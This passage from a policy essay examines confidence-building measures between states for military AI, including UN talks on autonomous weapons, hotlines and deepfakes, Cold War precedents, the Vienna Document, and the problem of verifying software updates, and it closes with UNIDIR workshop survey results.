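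The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. The most detailed account, Løvold's (2026) *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, appeared in a newsletter of Lex International, an advocacy group that wanted a stronger result. A clear majority had backed negotiations on a binding protocol by 2028. Over the last two days the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", then an instrument with binding and non-binding parts, and finally just "an instrument". At about two in the morning the draft still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three they had been removed. States agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

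News agencies gave similar accounts of the outcome. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the talks will continue for two more years and could lead to an accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half empty. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker wording to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel.

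The dispute that Anand and Puscas described in 2023 is therefore still unresolved. Because the instrument's legal force is undecided, it could include compulsory annual reports, as in Protocol VI, or a voluntary exchange of policies like the one the US-led group proposed. The voluntary exchange has the better chance under the consensus rule, since the United States and Russia both proposed something like it in 2022 and either can block the other's proposals. Governments can also start exchanging review practices now, without a CCW mandate.

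Løvold expects states that want binding rules to pursue them outside the CCW. Those states could then require each other to report without the consent of Russia or the United States. But neither country would have to report unless it joined, so the members would still depend on voluntary exchanges for information from them.

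## Communication between states, arms-control precedents and their limits

Governments can take months to exchange policies on autonomous weapons, but in a crisis they may have only minutes to decide whether to believe what a rival tells them. In their report on the 2021 Innovations Dialogue, Anand and Bianco explain why deepfakes make that decision harder. Trust between states depends on being able to learn what others want and do, and to believe it. A deepfake can persuade a government of something false. Because deepfakes exist, anyone caught on a genuine recording can also claim it is fake, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend".

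### Forged messages and doubtful real ones

In the report's gravest scenario, described by nuclear risk specialist Petr Topychkanov, someone uses a deepfake to claim that a nuclear-armed state has put its arsenal on high alert, and other nuclear powers raise their own alert levels in response. Anand and Bianco add that a deepfake alone may not lead to the use of nuclear weapons, but could undermine stability between nuclear-armed rivals.

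Forged satellite images are a more direct threat to arms control. Armed forces use satellite images to plan missions, and outside experts increasingly use commercial ones to check whether states are keeping their agreements. A government could forge an image to accuse a rival of a violation, or dismiss an authentic image of its own violation as a deepfake.

Kerstin Vignard said that "believing is seeing", meaning that people rarely question material that fits what they already think. In the invented case, B's analysts already fear an attack by A, so they could easily accept a forged order from A's chief of staff. Moliehi Makumane pointed out that states differ in their ability to detect deepfakes and trace where they came from. If B is less able to do this than A, it may have to ask an ally whether the order is genuine, and then decide whether to trust the ally.

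The actual cases in the report are smaller. In 2019, for example, someone allegedly used AI to imitate a chief executive's voice and persuaded an employee to transfer more than €200,000.

Most of the remedies that speakers discussed would work slowly. They may make societies harder to fool, but they would not help a duty officer who has just received a suspicious order. Kaja Ciglic of Microsoft wanted governments and companies to teach people to judge online material critically. Amandeep Gill, then at the health research organisation I-DAIR, called for more "trust brokers", institutions where parties can build trust, and argued that states build trust by working together on large problems. Gill also discussed a high-level political commitment to the UN's eleven norms for state behaviour in cyberspace, which might one day support an international body comparable to the International Atomic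 Energy Agency.

### What this implies for a hotline

Anand and Bianco do not include a hotline in these scenarios or remedies, so its role here is an inference from their argument. Because a caller's voice may be forged, the equipment has to verify who is calling. It can do this with a digital signature, a code that the sender's equipment computes from the message and a secret key. The receiver's equipment checks the code with the matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the message or signed it with a different key.

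Signatures would also reduce the liar's dividend. If state A promises in a signed hotline message to hold fire and then shoots, it can hardly dismiss the promise as a deepfake unless it claims that someone stole its signing key.

A signature identifies the sender of a message but does not show that the message is true. If state B asks whether state A has ordered an attack, A can sign "no" whether or not it has. An honest officer in A could also sign and forward a satellite image without knowing it is forged. B therefore needs to check what A says against something it can observe for itself, such as where A's tanks are.

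### Cold War and European precedents

The best-known hotline is the one the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on in 1963 so that their leaders could communicate directly in a military crisis. In the 2024 report that concluded UNIDIR's project on CBMs for AI, Puscas describes it as a limited but practical measure. The hotline carried written messages over a wire telegraph circuit and a radiotelegraph circuit, so nobody had to recognise a voice. The two governments used it on several occasions, including the Arab–Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973.

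In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea agreement, which dealt with warships and aircraft that followed and harassed each other. It barred commanders from simulating attacks on the other side's ships and required them to signal their intentions when manoeuvring nearby. It also provided for notices of dangerous exercises and regular meetings between the two navies. Neither side had to give up a ship or explain how its weapons worked, and a captain could see from the bridge whether the other side was following the rules.

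Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American researchers, have proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement on this model. According to Puscas's 2022 summary, it would set rules of acceptable behaviour for autonomous military systems, have states share information about where they deploy them, and open channels for consultation between armed forces. States could also observe whether others followed such rules. If states A and B agreed that uncrewed boats must stay 500 metres from the other side's ships, B could check the distance by radar without seeing A's code.

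The Vienna Document, first adopted in 1990, is more elaborate. It is an agreement among the 57 participating states of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which include Russia and the United States. According to the OSCE, it originated in the fear that one of the Cold War alliances might use a large exercise as cover for a surprise attack. As the Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) describes it, states exchange data every year on the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their forces, and can send teams to check each other's data on the spot. They also give notice of large exercises and invite observers to the largest. The document is politically rather than legally binding, and it mainly covers ground forces.

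States can also ask each other about unusual military activity. Motolko.help's *The Baltic states activated the risk reduction mechanism of the Vienna Document* reports that Lithuania, Latvia and Estonia made such a request to Belarus, which had 48 hours to answer.

In *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Nicolò Miotto, who works at the OSCE's Conflict Prevention Centre, describes how states could use these provisions for AI. He thinks states are unlikely to amend the Vienna Document soon, so he proposes voluntary measures modelled on it. States could add military AI to the information they already exchange on budgets, research and doctrine. A state that fields a new armoured vehicle with AI navigation could demonstrate it to the others, as the document already requires for new types of major weapons, without revealing the algorithm or the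 training data.

Miotto also applies the document's provisions on hazardous incidents. Suppose the navigation software of A's drone fails and the drone strays into B's airspace. A's designated contact point would quickly tell B's that this was a malfunction. The two governments could later discuss the incident and add the location, the type of system and the nature of the failure to a shared record. A's report alone would prove little, since A would also call a deliberate flight a malfunction, but a record of similar failures far from any border would make the explanation more credible.

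### Notice of an exercise and notice of a software update

Suppose states A and B both follow the Vienna Document, and A plans an exercise with 14,000 troops and 280 tanks. A must give B at least 42 days' notice, because the document requires this for exercises with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks. A must also invite observers, because the exercise is above the 13,000-troop threshold.

B can check much of this. Its satellites can spot tanks on railway wagons, and its observers can talk to officers and see which units have come. If A has declared 280 tanks and B counts 500, A has to explain the difference. The notice period is also useful because moving an army takes time. If tanks start gathering near the river without notice, B has some warning before A can attack in strength.

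Now suppose A wants to give notice of an update to its target-recommending system. The system scores every vehicle from 0 to 1 for its resemblance to a rocket launcher and recommends those above 0.9. In a test with 1,000 civilian lorries, ten score that high. To miss fewer real launchers, A's engineers change a single number, lowering the threshold to 0.7, and the system now recommends sixty of the lorries. In the same month they rewrite 50,000 lines of code for the map display, which has no effect on the recommendations.

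A notification threshold based on the amount of changed code would cover the new map but not the sixty lorries. It would be better to require notice based on effects, for example whenever the error rate for civilian vehicles rises by one percentage point. But A would run that test itself, with its own pictures, and B could not repeat it without the software.

B could not observe the update either, because A can install it on every battery overnight without changing how the guns look. If A invites B's officers to a demonstration, they see how one version behaves on one day, and A can install another version after they leave. A could give B a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code computed from the software that changes if anyone alters the software. Inspectors could then check that two copies are identical without reading them. But they would need access to the computers in A's batteries,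 and would have to trust each computer to report the software it was really running.

The 42-day notice period is poorly suited to military AI. An army that updates its software weekly would always have about six notices pending, and it would be unlikely to wait six weeks to correct a fault during a war.

Puscas reproduces questions that UN experts on outer space drew up in 2013 to test whether a CBM is workable, including who could confirm that a state has carried out the measure, and how. B could use satellites and observers to confirm this for the exercise, but only A could confirm it for the update.

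Miotto would avoid this problem by focusing on hardware. If a state sends AI-navigated drones to its border, its neighbours may care more about why the drones are there than about whether the software works well, and they can count the drones. This approach is good when AI comes in new equipment, but much weaker when an army installs AI on guns it already has, as A did, because the number of guns stays the same.

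### Secrecy, suppliers and unwilling rivals

Miotto thinks states are unlikely to publish system cards, which set out what an AI model can do and where it fails, for the same reason that A would keep its test data from B. Cyber security has the same problem, but progress there is somewhat encouraging. Between 2013 and 2016 the OSCE adopted sixteen voluntary cyber CBMs, ranging from exchanges on doctrine to the reporting of vulnerabilities. Research on cyber CBMs suggests that even states that distrust each other may share their doctrine and how they organise their forces, but are unlikely to let each other watch cyber exercises.

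Self-reporting also has a poor record in biology. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to file yearly CBM forms about their laboratories, disease outbreaks and vaccine plants. UNIDIR experts whom Puscas consulted said that few states file them consistently. Some lack trained staff, but unwillingness is the bigger obstacle. Honest governments sometimes submit wrong information because their agencies have not coordinated, which can create the suspicion that the forms are meant to remove.

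A defence ministry may not know what has changed in its own AI system. In a tabletop exercise at UNIDIR's 2025 regional consultations, participants played officials who had two months to buy three AI systems. Afina reports that many wanted the supplier to hand over all maintenance, including retraining, but that most of them also said their states lacked the people and skills to do it. Such a state would have to rely on a company, possibly a foreign one, to tell it about an update before it could tell its neighbours. Participants also worried that a company might sell the same system to their adversaries. Contracts could forbid this, but a state with little money or expertise may not be able to insist on it.

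The most basic limit is that a rival can refuse to take part. Russia and NATO members have each said that the Vienna Document needs modernising, but never at the same time, as the Arms Control Association notes. From 2020 many states stopped hosting inspections, citing the pandemic. Several governments tried to use the document's procedure for unusual military activity when Russia massed troops near Ukraine in April 2021, and again that December, two months before Russia invaded.

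This record shows that a CBM cannot restrain a government that has decided to attack. It does less to weaken the case for CBMs between governments that want to avoid a war and fear entering one by accident. Puscas concedes that states may implement CBMs selectively, use them to deceive, or drop them after a change in domestic politics. But a general ban on AI is unrealistic, and states have sometimes joined CBMs because they are voluntary. A treaty with inspections would be more valuable to a state than a hotline, but the state cannot get such a treaty if its rival refuses to sign.

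Miotto argues that states can negotiate CBMs effectively only once they have rebuilt some confidence. Yet Washington and Moscow agreed on their hotline less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis, when they had very little confidence in each other but shared a fear of nuclear war by mistake. That fear seems to be enough for a hotline, which costs little and reveals nothing about either side's weapons. Miotto is probably right about inspections and detailed data exchanges, which require more of each side.

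### What states told UNIDIR

In late May 2024, UNIDIR held a closed workshop on confidence-building measures for AI with delegates from all the UN's regional groups. The delegates scored possible measures from 1 (none) to 4 (high) for both political acceptability and expected impact. Puscas gives the average scores, some of which follow.

| Measure | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Commit publicly to writing a national AI strategy | 3.7 | 3.3 |
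| Publish lessons from testing AI | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular talks between armed forces on scenarios that may escalate | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Fund or train experts for legal reviews | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Agree on principles or limits for high-risk uses | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Publish how legal reviews work | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New international mechanism on AI safety | 2.8 | 3.1 |
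| New UN expert group on CBMs for AI | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Puscas warns that the scores illustrate the views of the states in the room, not those of all UN members. The report doesn't give the number of states that voted, so small differences in score mean little. Still, the most acceptable measure was a national strategy, which a government can write alone and which commits it to little. Agreed limits on high-risk uses scored highest for impact but were clearly less acceptable. Talks between armed forces scored well on both, perhaps because they deal with dangerous situations without requiring a commitment.

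The low score for a new expert group may reflect fatigue more than hostility. Small delegations already struggle to attend every meeting, and one participant warned against "the proliferation of non-proliferation discussions". The survey's list did not include a hotline or advance notice of deployments, the measures closest to the Cold War precedents, so we don't know how states would have rated them. Delegates did suggest incident reports and a way to signal that a system had behaved unexpectedly.

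The 2025 consultations took place in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina reports that participants in the round tables with industry, researchers and civil society stressed the value of hotlines and shared incident reports. They also wanted verification but did not settle how it would work for software. As an example of "low-hanging fruit", they mentioned the November 2024 statement by Presidents Xi and Biden that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. Other nuclear-armed states could join the statement, which is easy to agree on because it does not require states to disclose anything to each other.

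In four of the five regions, the tabletop exercise had a second part in which participants reviewed an incident after an AI system had done harm. Participants wanted to suspend the system, send in investigators and communicate with neighbouring states. Some of the harm occurred even though the system had worked as intended, so a state using a hotline will not always be able to truthfully blame a malfunction. It might have to admit that its software did what it was built to do and that its officers had not foreseen the result.

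The UN General Assembly has also taken up military AI beyond autonomous weapons. Resolution 79/239, adopted in December 2024, asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on the subject. Resolution 80/58, adopted a year later, provided for informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026. Such talks are closer than a new expert group to what workshop participants found acceptable. They give states a place to propose a hotline or an incidents agreement, but neither resolution obliges a government to disclose anything to a rival.
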